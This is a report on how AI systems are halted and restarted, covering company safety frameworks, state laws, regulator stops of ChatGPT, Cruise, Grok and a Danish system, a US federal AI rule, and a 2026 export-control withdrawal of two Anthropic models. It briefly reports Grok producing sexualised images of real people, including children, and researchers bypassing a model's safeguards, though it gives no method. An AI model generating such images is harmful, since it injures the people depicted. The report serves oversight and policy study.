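In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always maintained that it would act if capabilities outpaced safety. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said its most capable models did not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Axios saw this as a reversal of roles, because Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious in public. Much of OpenAI's pause followed from the Hugging Face incident, so the companies' different decisions cannot be explained simply by OpenAI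 keeping its halt clause and Anthropic dropping its own.

The episode is still relevant to Anthropic's argument about competition. OpenAI held back important work for several weeks, then released what it called its most capable widely available model, and it remained among the leading developers. This is little evidence about the effects of a year-long pause, which is closer to what Anthropic feared.

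### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking safety commitments in the same framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and possibly of breaking California law as a result (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI disputes the claim.

The framework is unclear about which models need safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model acts contrary to what people intend. OpenAI must have these safeguards before using a model with High cybersecurity capability on a large scale inside the company. But the framework describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The requirement could therefore cover every model with High cybersecurity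 capability or only those that also have long-range autonomy.

The broad reading fits the text better. The list of required safeguards does not mention autonomy as a condition. And one way OpenAI can satisfy the requirement is to show that the model cannot act autonomously. That option would be pointless if the requirement applied only to autonomous models.

The choice of reading also determines whether missing evidence counts against the company. Suppose a company has no reliable test of long-range autonomy. Under the narrow reading, nobody has shown that the model is autonomous, so the company needs no safeguards against misalignment. Under the broad reading, the company has not shown that the model lacks autonomy, so it must provide the safeguards or keep the model out of large-scale internal use. The two versions of the shop's clause differ in the same way, but here a single sentence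 supports both readings.

Without a law, such a dispute would affect little beyond the company's reputation. Academics who grade these policies can point out vague wording, but unlike a court, they have no power to settle what it means.

### What the state laws change

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework can therefore be breaking the law, and Nolan reports that OpenAI could face millions of dollars in penalties if the accusation is correct. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. Williams and Freund add that companies must report on catastrophic risks every quarter.

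Two similar laws take effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

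| Law | In force from | Deadline for reporting incidents | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Makes the published framework binding |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | Faster reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Not compared here | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |

These laws mainly cover publishing, reporting and checking. They do not set a level of risk at which a developer must stop a model. If a company's framework includes a duty to pause, the law can make that duty enforceable, but it does not create one for a company that never promised to pause. Because vague frameworks are harder to violate, strict enforcement could make companies more cautious about what they promise.

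A company can also loosen its framework later. California requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Such a rule would allow changes like Anthropic's February 2026 revision, which the company published with its reasons.

It also matters which document counts as the framework. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework and calls the RSP voluntary. OpenAI (2026) announced a similar arrangement in May, three months after the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. It wrote a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to match California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The new framework overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI states that the two together describe its practices. But OpenAI reserves the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

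There are good reasons to keep the voluntary document separate from the one the law requires. The laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways, and a company may want to try stricter rules without being fined for every mistake. But the separation also makes it less certain that a court could enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary document. To enforce the clause on halting development of a Critical model, someone would first have to show that the clause is part of the framework that SB 53 makes binding, and then that OpenAI violated the clause.

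## Systems that regulators stopped and the terms for restarting them

When Anthropic or OpenAI pauses work under its own policy, it decides when to resume, but a regulator that stops a company's system has to agree with the company on terms for restarting it. Regulators have had to do this with ChatGPT in Italy, Cruise's driverless taxis in California, and the chatbot Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia. In Denmark, an oversight authority shut down an AI system at the police intelligence service. The US government has set its own agencies a deadline for switching off high-impact AI that lacks safeguards. Most organisations known to have abandoned an algorithm because of its harms, however, did so without being ordered to.

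### How organisations come to abandon an algorithm

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns to make an organisation abandon an algorithm because of harm it had caused or might cause. They began with cases from the research literature, then reviewed every incident posted before January 2024 in three public databases of such harms. They also asked activists and academics for examples and searched for cases outside the United States and Europe. They chose cases that covered many fields and had enough public documentation, and stopped adding cases once new ones revealed no new themes.

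For each case, the researchers built a timeline of the main events and recorded who ran the algorithm, who criticised it, whether and how it ended, and whether the owner gave a reason. They found six phases that often recur, though not always in the same order. Someone discovers the algorithm or its harm, and critics gather evidence, publicise it and argue with the owner. The owner or an authority then decides whether to repair the algorithm, abandon it or leave it alone. The researchers call the last phase death, and it covers what happens after an algorithm is gone.

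Owners had abandoned 24 of the 40 algorithms, most by choice. Johnson and colleagues don't say exactly how many were abandoned by choice and how many for legal reasons. In their list of cases, about eight systems faced a court ruling, a legal settlement or a new ban. Two more owners, Rite Aid and the city of Pittsburgh, had already stopped using their systems when they were banned from doing so. Pittsburgh had ended a trial of predictive policing about three months before its city council banned the practice.

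An agency that chooses to stop using a system may still be under considerable pressure. No law required Oregon's human services department to drop its tool for screening reports of child abuse, but it did so two weeks after an Associated Press story about similar tools, and after a US senator had asked about racial bias.

Owners who chose to stop their systems could do so quickly. The US National Eating Disorders Association shut down its chatbot Tessa two days after an activist posted screenshots of it giving dieting advice. Every case that ended through a court or a regulator took much longer, often several years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts before they secured a settlement over an algorithm that had cut care budgets.

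What depended on the algorithm also mattered. A chatbot can be shut down overnight, but when a court ruled against the algorithm that set home-care hours in Arkansas, officials had to quickly find another way to assess people. Johnson and colleagues therefore advise owners to plan and budget for a fallback. The same advice would suit anyone drafting a cessation clause, because a regulator will hesitate to stop a system that nothing can replace.

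Stopping an algorithm seldom undid its effects. Most owners left past decisions in place, so rejected job applicants, for instance, were not reconsidered. Other customers could also keep using the product. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen, its maker renamed itself Geolitica and still had contracts with dozens of other cities. The study counts PredPol as abandoned because at least one customer had dropped it.

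The 24 out of 40 is not a success rate, because the researchers needed well-documented cases and could not include algorithms that owners dropped quietly or that nobody noticed. They also relied on public sources, and they suspect that some owners had unstated reasons, such as money. The study does establish that publicity can end an algorithm faster than a court can. It is less informative about restarts, because it treats abandonment as the alternative to repair, while regulators who stop a system often want it repaired.

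### Italy's halt of ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, ChatGPT leaked some users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), a report by the Italian news agency AGI. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy until it complied with privacy law.

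The leak drew attention to ChatGPT, but the Garante based its order on broader suspicions. It believed that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), its later decision in the case, also records that ChatGPT gave out false information about people. The service was meant for users over 13 but did not check their age, so younger children could receive unsuitable answers.

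The order relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to report what it had done. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The order did not mention switching off the service, but a chatbot can hardly answer people without processing what they type.

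The Garante's president issued the order alone under an urgency procedure. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) notes that the authority ratified it at a meeting on April 8, when Italians had been without ChatGPT for about a week. The Garante did not have to prove first that anyone had been harmed. Under the GDPR, a company must be able to demonstrate that it complies, so OpenAI's missing notices and age checks counted against it from the start.

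The two sides then negotiated quickly. They held a video meeting in the first week of April, and on April 11 the Garante set its terms. It would suspend the halt if OpenAI adopted the required measures by April 30, according to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data
- let people object to the use of their data for training
- let people have false information about them corrected or, where that was technically impossible, deleted
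- base its training on consent or on a "legitimate interest", and no longer on its contract with users
- ask users their age.

OpenAI could meet some of the terms after the restart. It had until May 31 to submit a plan for real age verification and until September 30 to introduce the system. It also had to run a publicity campaign about people's rights. The Garante let ChatGPT return partly because of these promises, which it could enforce by reimposing the halt.

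ChatGPT came back on April 28, four weeks after the block. OpenAI had published the notice and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and new users had to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's consent. The company said it could not yet correct false statements inside the model but offered to delete them, and the Garante accepted this.

Anyone could easily check all of this evidence by opening the website and looking for the notice, the form and the age question. But none of it measured whether the problems had been fixed. A ten-year-old can click a button that confirms an age of 18. For the inaccuracy complaint, OpenAI had to offer victims a remedy, but it did not have to show that ChatGPT had begun to make fewer false statements about people.

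In its November 2024 decision, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and announced an appeal. The authority had agreed on a restart in less than a month but took 19 months to decide whether the original conduct was unlawful. A quick stop nearly always comes before such a finding, since it has to rest on suspicion. That makes the restart condition more important, because a company later found innocent will already have borne the losses from the stop.

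The Garante has since blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and it had earlier banned Clearview AI from processing Italians' faces. Such orders are not always fully effective. Many Italians, for example, found ways around the block on ChatGPT.

### The suspension of Cruise's driverless permits

Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, needed permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to put its cars on the road. The DMV was therefore able to stop Cruise without using privacy law.

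On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met with the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed a video that ended when the taxi first stopped, and did not mention that the taxi had moved again. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole recording.

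Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, published its findings in January 2024. It concluded that staff had tried to play the full video in their meetings with officials, but that a poor internet connection may have kept the officials from seeing all of it. Nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The firm found no proof that Cruise had deliberately tried to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

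On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for testing and operating cars without a driver, effective immediately. California's rules allow this when a manufacturer's vehicles are not safe for public roads or when the manufacturer has misrepresented information about their safety, and the DMV relied on both grounds. Cruise kept a separate permit for tests with a human safety driver. Two days later it voluntarily stopped its driverless cars in the rest of the country.

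The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps for getting its permits back and would decide whether the company had completed them. The suspension had no end date, so the cars would stay off the road until the DMV was satisfied.

The fault was apparently not hard to fix. In November, Cruise recalled the software in its 950 cars and changed how they responded after a collision. But new software could not resolve the second ground for the suspension. The DMV depends heavily on a company's own recordings and crash reports to judge whether its driverless cars are safe, and it had just found that it could not rely on Cruise's.

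Cruise's chief executive resigned that month, and the company dismissed nine other managers in December. In 2024 it paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission and $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency over incomplete crash reports. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. These sums were small for a company that had been losing hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter, and the loss of its permits did far more damage.

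Cruise returned to some cities with human drivers at the wheel, but it had not regained its driverless permits in California by December 10, 2024, when General Motors stopped funding the taxi business 413 days after the suspension. The DMV therefore never had to decide whether the cars had become safe enough. It did not stop driverless taxis in general, and Cruise's competitor Waymo carried passengers in San Francisco throughout.

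The second ground is the most useful part of the case for anyone drafting a cessation clause. If a company's only worry is that a regulator will find its system dangerous, it gains by showing as little as possible. Making concealment a separate trigger removes some of that gain. The regulator still needs a way to discover the concealment, and in California it found out from another agency that had seen the full recording.

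### The blocks on Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Grok produced such images on a large scale, including some of children. Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, and the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission did the same the next day.

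Indonesia relied on a 2020 regulation that makes online services responsible for keeping prohibited content off their systems. Malaysia acted under its communications law. Both governments could require internet providers to block access, so neither needed xAI's cooperation. In Italy, by contrast, OpenAI itself turned off ChatGPT.

Before blocking Grok, Malaysia's commission tried to get the problem fixed by sending notices to X and xAI on January 3 and January 8. It found that their replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images, which can happen only after an image has been made and seen, too late for the person in it. The commission announced that Grok would stay blocked until effective safeguards were in place, particularly for women and children. This was an "unless" clause, but it set no numerical threshold for "effective".

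In mid-January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Malaysia restored access on January 23, after 12 days. It said that it would keep monitoring the service and that X had introduced the required measures. Indonesia restored access on February 1, 22 days after its block, having received a letter from X listing steps against misuse. The restoration was conditional, and Indonesia could block Grok again if there were further violations.

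A letter in which a company describes what it has done or intends to do is weak evidence that the measures work, so the regulator still has to check. Testing an image generator is easy, since an official with a few consenting colleagues can send it a hundred requests in an afternoon and count the refusals. When Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain did something similar in the last week of January, Grok still produced sexualised images in response to most of their requests. The safeguards may have been stricter in Malaysia, but a published test there could have shown whether they were.

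It is also hard to tell how much the two blocks achieved. By mid-January, authorities in Britain and California were investigating Grok too, and X had changed its rules for users everywhere. The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia may have sped up that change, but they could hardly have caused it alone.

### The closure of a Danish intelligence system

The Danish case differs because the deployer is itself part of the state and works in secret. Støyva (2026), in *Tilsyn stengte KI-system hos dansk politis e-tjeneste*, reported on July 2 that an oversight authority had closed an AI system at PET, the police intelligence service, after security problems came to light. A security problem can be reason enough to stop even a system that makes no mistakes, because the people in an intelligence database are in danger if outsiders can get into it.

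Italians could check the block on ChatGPT by opening its website, and people in San Francisco could see whether a Cruise car had someone at the wheel. The public can't see what runs on an intelligence service's computers, so whether a system there is off, and stays off, depends on how much access the overseers have and how often they return.

### Comparing the stops

| | ChatGPT, Italy | Cruise, California | Grok, Indonesia | Grok, Malaysia | PET's system, Denmark |
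|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Suspected breaches of privacy law | A dragged pedestrian and incomplete disclosure | Sexualised images of real people | Sexualised images of real people | Security problems |
| Legal power | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | Permit rules for driverless cars | Regulation of online services | Communications law | – |
| Judge | Data protection authority | Department of Motor Vehicles | Communications ministry | Communications commission | Oversight authority |
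| Restart condition | A list of measures, some due later | Steps to the DMV's satisfaction | Steps against misuse | Effective safeguards | – |
| Proof accepted | Notices, forms and an age question | None | A letter from X | Measures the regulator considered in place | – |
| Days stopped | 28 | 413, until the owner gave up | 22 | 12 | – |
| Later events | €15 million fine | Fines, and the end of the taxi business | Return on conditions | Continued monitoring | – |

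Regulators can stop a popular AI service within days, and the regulators in these cases did not wait for final proof of a violation. Companies negotiated restarts by offering what they could deliver soon, and the regulator decided whether that was enough. OpenAI could write a privacy notice in a week, and X could change a filter. Cruise had to restore its credibility, which has no standard procedure, and it was the only one of the three that never came back. With so few cases, the difference in outcome may be a coincidence.

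None of the cases shows whether the risk fell. Showing that would require measuring harm before the stop and after the restart, and counting complaints is not enough. Suppose a regulator receives 100 complaints a week about a chatbot before blocking it and 40 a week after it restarts. If 60% of the users have left in the meantime, the number of complaints per user has not changed. The regulator would need to know how many people use the service and for what, and the company usually holds those figures.

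The table is also limited to cases that governments announced and newspapers reported. It would omit cases in which a regulator got what it wanted by privately threatening a stop, or considered a stop but backed down. ChatGPT and Grok returned within a month, but that is not enough to conclude that stopped systems usually do.

### The US government's rule for its own AI

A rule that applies to many systems, with one deadline and a public list, should give better evidence than a few famous cases. The US government has had such a rule since April 3, 2025, in OMB memo M-25-21. The memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), gave agencies 365 days to put minimum safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI.

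The memo contains two cessation clauses. The one in the main text applies only if proper risk mitigation is impossible, so an agency can keep using a system while it looks for a solution. The stricter clause, in the appendix, says that an agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality" if a high-impact use does not comply with the minimum practices. If a veterans' hospital had an accurate tool for reading scans that nobody had formally assessed, the main text would let the hospital keep using it, because someone could still do the assessment. The appendix would require the hospital to switch it off after the deadline, even without any sign that it had harmed a patient.

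AI is high-impact if its output serves as a "principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The minimum practices for high-impact AI are testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a way for people to appeal, and a way for users and the public to comment. A stopped system must meet the same requirements before it can restart. Few cessation clauses are as easy to apply, because it is simple to check whether someone has written an impact assessment, although a poor assessment also meets the requirement.

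Each agency assesses its own systems. An independent reviewer must check the impact assessment, but the reviewer may work for the same agency if they had no part in developing the system. An agency official signs to accept the risk. The memo sets no penalty for continuing to use a non-compliant system, and it expressly creates no rights for the public, so someone denied a benefit by such a system could not rely on the memo alone in court.

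There are also several lawful ways to keep a system running without all the safeguards:

- A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves it.
- The chief AI officer can waive a requirement by finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.
- An official can find that a use does not meet the definition of high-impact, even if it belongs to a category that the memo presumes to be high-impact.
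- Intelligence agencies and national security systems are outside the rule.

A waiver makes sense when switching off a system would make people less safe, as it would if a fire-detection system in a government building lacked only an appeal procedure. The chief AI officer must renew each waiver every year and may not delegate the decision. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also required agencies to publish a summary of every active waiver and the reasons for it by April 3, 2026. A finding that a use is not high-impact has a much larger effect than a waiver, because it removes all the requirements at once.

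### What agencies did at the deadline

Agencies had faced a similar deadline before. M-24-10, a Biden administration memo, required them to stop using AI that affected rights or safety if it lacked safeguards after December 1, 2024. According to the government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024), agencies had identified 227 such uses by mid-December, and 206 of them (91%) had received extensions of up to a year. OMB granted the extensions after considering the agencies' reasons and plans, and which services might be interrupted if the AI went offline.

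M-25-21 replaced the earlier memo before the longest extensions ran out. An agency that missed the first deadline could therefore have kept a system running without full safeguards for 16 months, from December 2024 to April 2026, and never been in breach.

After the second deadline, the news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Their answers varied widely (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

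| Agency | What it did or reported |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four uses back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, and stated that it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot, and listed no appeal process for its other two high-impact uses |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short, but had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact use |
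| Energy | Relabelled two deployed uses as not high-impact, and waived one requirement for another use |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use, and had not met all requirements for another |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Published no update |

FedScoop could identify five uses that agencies stopped or pulled back, three that they relabelled and one that received a waiver. The true number of stops is probably higher, since Labor and NASA gave no figures. Still, five is very few compared with the 445 high-impact uses in the government's inventory for 2025, of which Government Executive (2026) attributes 215 to Veterans Affairs. Most agencies may have put the safeguards in place in time, but the clause did not reliably stop systems where they had not. NASA told FedScoop that its high-impact use had the proper guardrails,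 yet its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete. Read literally, the appendix required NASA to switch that system off.

Homeland Security's silence matters more than most because its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by their faces. The department had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept that as an excuse, since everyone had known the date for a year.

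The inventory doesn't show how often the clause has stopped a system. About 9% of its roughly 3,600 entries, or about 320, were "retired", according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. OMB's guidance defines a retired use as any whose development or use has ended since the previous inventory. Agencies don't have to give a reason, so a system that failed its safety test is listed the same way as one whose contract expired. After one year, the agency may drop the entry. Adding a field for the reason would let outsiders count the systems stopped under the clause.

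The four uses at Veterans Affairs are ambiguous for a similar reason. Agencies have to report on safeguards only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. Moving a system back to pre-deployment may mean that staff have stopped using it until it is safe, as the clause intends, but it also removes the system from the part of the inventory where missing safeguards would show.

### Relabelling systems as not high-impact

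Agencies judged that 110 uses in presumed high-impact categories were not high-impact, about one for every four uses they accepted as high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that many agencies gave the same reason, that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. She considers that test extremely narrow.

It is also hard to apply. Suppose an official decides 1,000 benefit claims after seeing an AI system's score for each, and follows the score in 970 cases. The agency can argue that the official makes every decision, and a claimant can reply that the score determines 97% of them. The rate of agreement doesn't show who is right, because a careful official and an accurate system would agree most of the time anyway. One would have to know what the official would have done without the score. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who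 worked on the Biden administration's rules, proposes asking only whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test is much easier to apply, but it would cover many trivial uses.

Some of the relabelling was surely correct. Two of the uses that the Department of Energy reclassified were Microsoft's Copilot assistants at a national laboratory, and agencies don't normally base decisions about people's rights on an office assistant that drafts emails. Other cases are less obvious. Under the memo, AI used to screen applicants for federal jobs is presumed to be high-impact. But FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the category. An agency that follows this advice could use such a tool without the minimum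 safeguards, and the duty to stop would not apply.

The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small companies, had reported no high-impact uses by the April deadline. M-25-21 presumes that AI used to decide on federal loans is high-impact, though the agency may not use AI in that way. In September its inspector general, an internal watchdog with considerable independence, found that the agency needed to classify high-impact uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general can recommend reclassifying a use, but under the memo the agency still decides whether to do so.

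## The US withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

OMB's memo applies only to AI that federal agencies use. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two commercial models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Congress had passed no law for stopping AI models, so the department used export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies may leave the country. It lifted the controls 18 days later without publishing a test of either model.

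### Nineteen days offline

The two models are versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) states that the US government, a British government institute and several private groups had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic as saying that the US government had also approved the release.

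Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power, then got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government learned of their report and acted within days of the launch.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary government review of new models |
| June 9 | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
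| June 12 | The Commerce Department demanded a licence for access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone |
| June 18 | Four members of Congress asked the department for its evidence |
| June 26 | The department let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department ended the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returned worldwide |

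### How a licence requirement shut out every customer

The department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a general rule requires. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

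Anthropic now needed a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. Export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to give either model to a Canadian engineer in its San Francisco office, but not to an American in Toronto.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Suppose a bank connects Fable 5 to a help desk for 1,000 employees. Anthropic receives requests from the bank's server and can't tell which employee typed them or what that employee's nationality is. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that requests can also come from automated agents and from other companies' products.

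Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, which turned a restriction on some users into what EU law would call a recall. It left its older models running. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. With more time, Anthropic might have restored the models to customers who could prove that all their users were American.

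### Was it legal?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on two provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows a licence requirement if there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach foreign military intelligence.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis. But the regulation is tied to particular countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered all foreigners worldwide. The law firm calls that scope unprecedented.

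It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet is an export, because the model weights stay on the provider's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

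Rozenshtein still considers the department's authority plausible. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes attack code written by a model. That argument supports controlling dangerous outputs, but it supports banning all foreign access only if the model's safeguards cannot keep those outputs from users. The legal dispute therefore depends largely on how well the safeguards work.

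Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to set the order aside. The department then lifted the controls, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. A short stop can do a lot of damage and still end before a judge rules on it.

### Who judged the risk, and on what evidence

Lutnick signed the letter, and his department assessed the risk that the models would reach hostile users. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that National Security Agency reviewers and Amazon executives had raised concerns. None of these assessments is public.

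Reuters, which saw the letter, reports that Lutnick cited the danger of military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. But Bloomberg News, which also had a copy, found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Anthropic wrote on the day of the order that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way to bypass the safeguards.

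Anthropic later reviewed the researchers' report and tested other models on the same tasks. It found that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results without anyone bypassing a safeguard. This suggests that the bypass gave attackers no capability beyond what other models already offered.

The government interpreted the same report very differently. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the researchers had shown the "operability of a cyber weapon". The two sides disagree about how much a limited demonstration reveals. If the method also unlocked abilities meant to be exclusive to Mythos 5, the harmless first results would not be very reassuring. Anthropic says the method did not unlock those abilities and reached only behaviour the company had blocked as an extra precaution.

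An independent team could have settled much of this by applying the method to harder tasks and publishing how often it worked. The department had suitable staff at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, this weakens the case for the order, since the old safeguards were in place on June 12. But only Anthropic's summary is public, and even very strong safeguards may be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model.

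On June 18, two House Democrats and two House Republicans raised many of these points with Lutnick. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they requested the technical evaluations and asked whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. They also asked what criteria it would use to restore access and who would decide.

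They also asked how long Anthropic had to respond before the order. Sacks said that the administration first asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. But the person close to the company told Reuters that the administration had contacted Anthropic on Friday, the day of the letter. These accounts can all be true, in which case Anthropic had a few hours to respond. A company facing an order under Article 79 of the EU AI Act would normally get at least ten working days to respond.

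### What Anthropic agreed to

The June 12 letter let Anthropic apply for licences but did not specify what would end the controls. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, and two further letters from Lutnick settled the matter.

In the letter of June 26, he exempted Mythos 5 from the restrictions for a list of approved institutions and for foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. He cited "significant progress" and "appropriate safeguards", and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He did not change the restrictions on Fable 5.

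The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That makes sense if the danger depends mainly on who uses a model. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials also worried about a Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. A list of approved users could solve that problem in a way that better safeguards would not have.

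The exemption for employees also mattered because, as Rozenshtein had warned, export controls could keep some of the researchers needed to fix a model from using it. Anthropic spent the first two weeks repairing Fable 5's safeguards while an order barred its foreign staff from both models without a licence.

The June 30 letter ended the controls. The table separates what Anthropic has published from what only journalists who saw the letters have reported.

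| Term | Source |
|---|---|
| A new classifier that blocks the researchers' method in over 99% of cases | Published by Anthropic |
| Early government access to powerful new models and their safeguards | Published by Anthropic |
| Quick notice to the government of serious ways past the safeguards | Published by Anthropic |
| Staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard | Published by Anthropic |
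| Detecting and addressing security risks, and reporting malicious activity | Letter of June 30, seen by Reuters |
| Working with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models | Letter of June 30, seen by Reuters |
| The department's right to reimpose controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change | Letter of June 30, seen by Reuters |
| The content of those protocols | Not public |

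*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the commitments in the letter. Anthropic published a more detailed list but describes it as partly a continuation of earlier work with the government, so not every item was a condition for restarting.

Of the terms, only the classifier has a measured success rate, and that rate covers a single attack method. A classifier that blocks 99% of one kind of attack can still miss another kind entirely. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The other terms concern future conduct. To bring back the two models, Anthropic promised the government a role in the release of later ones, and Lutnick kept the power to decide whether the company was doing enough.

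### The arguments over the order

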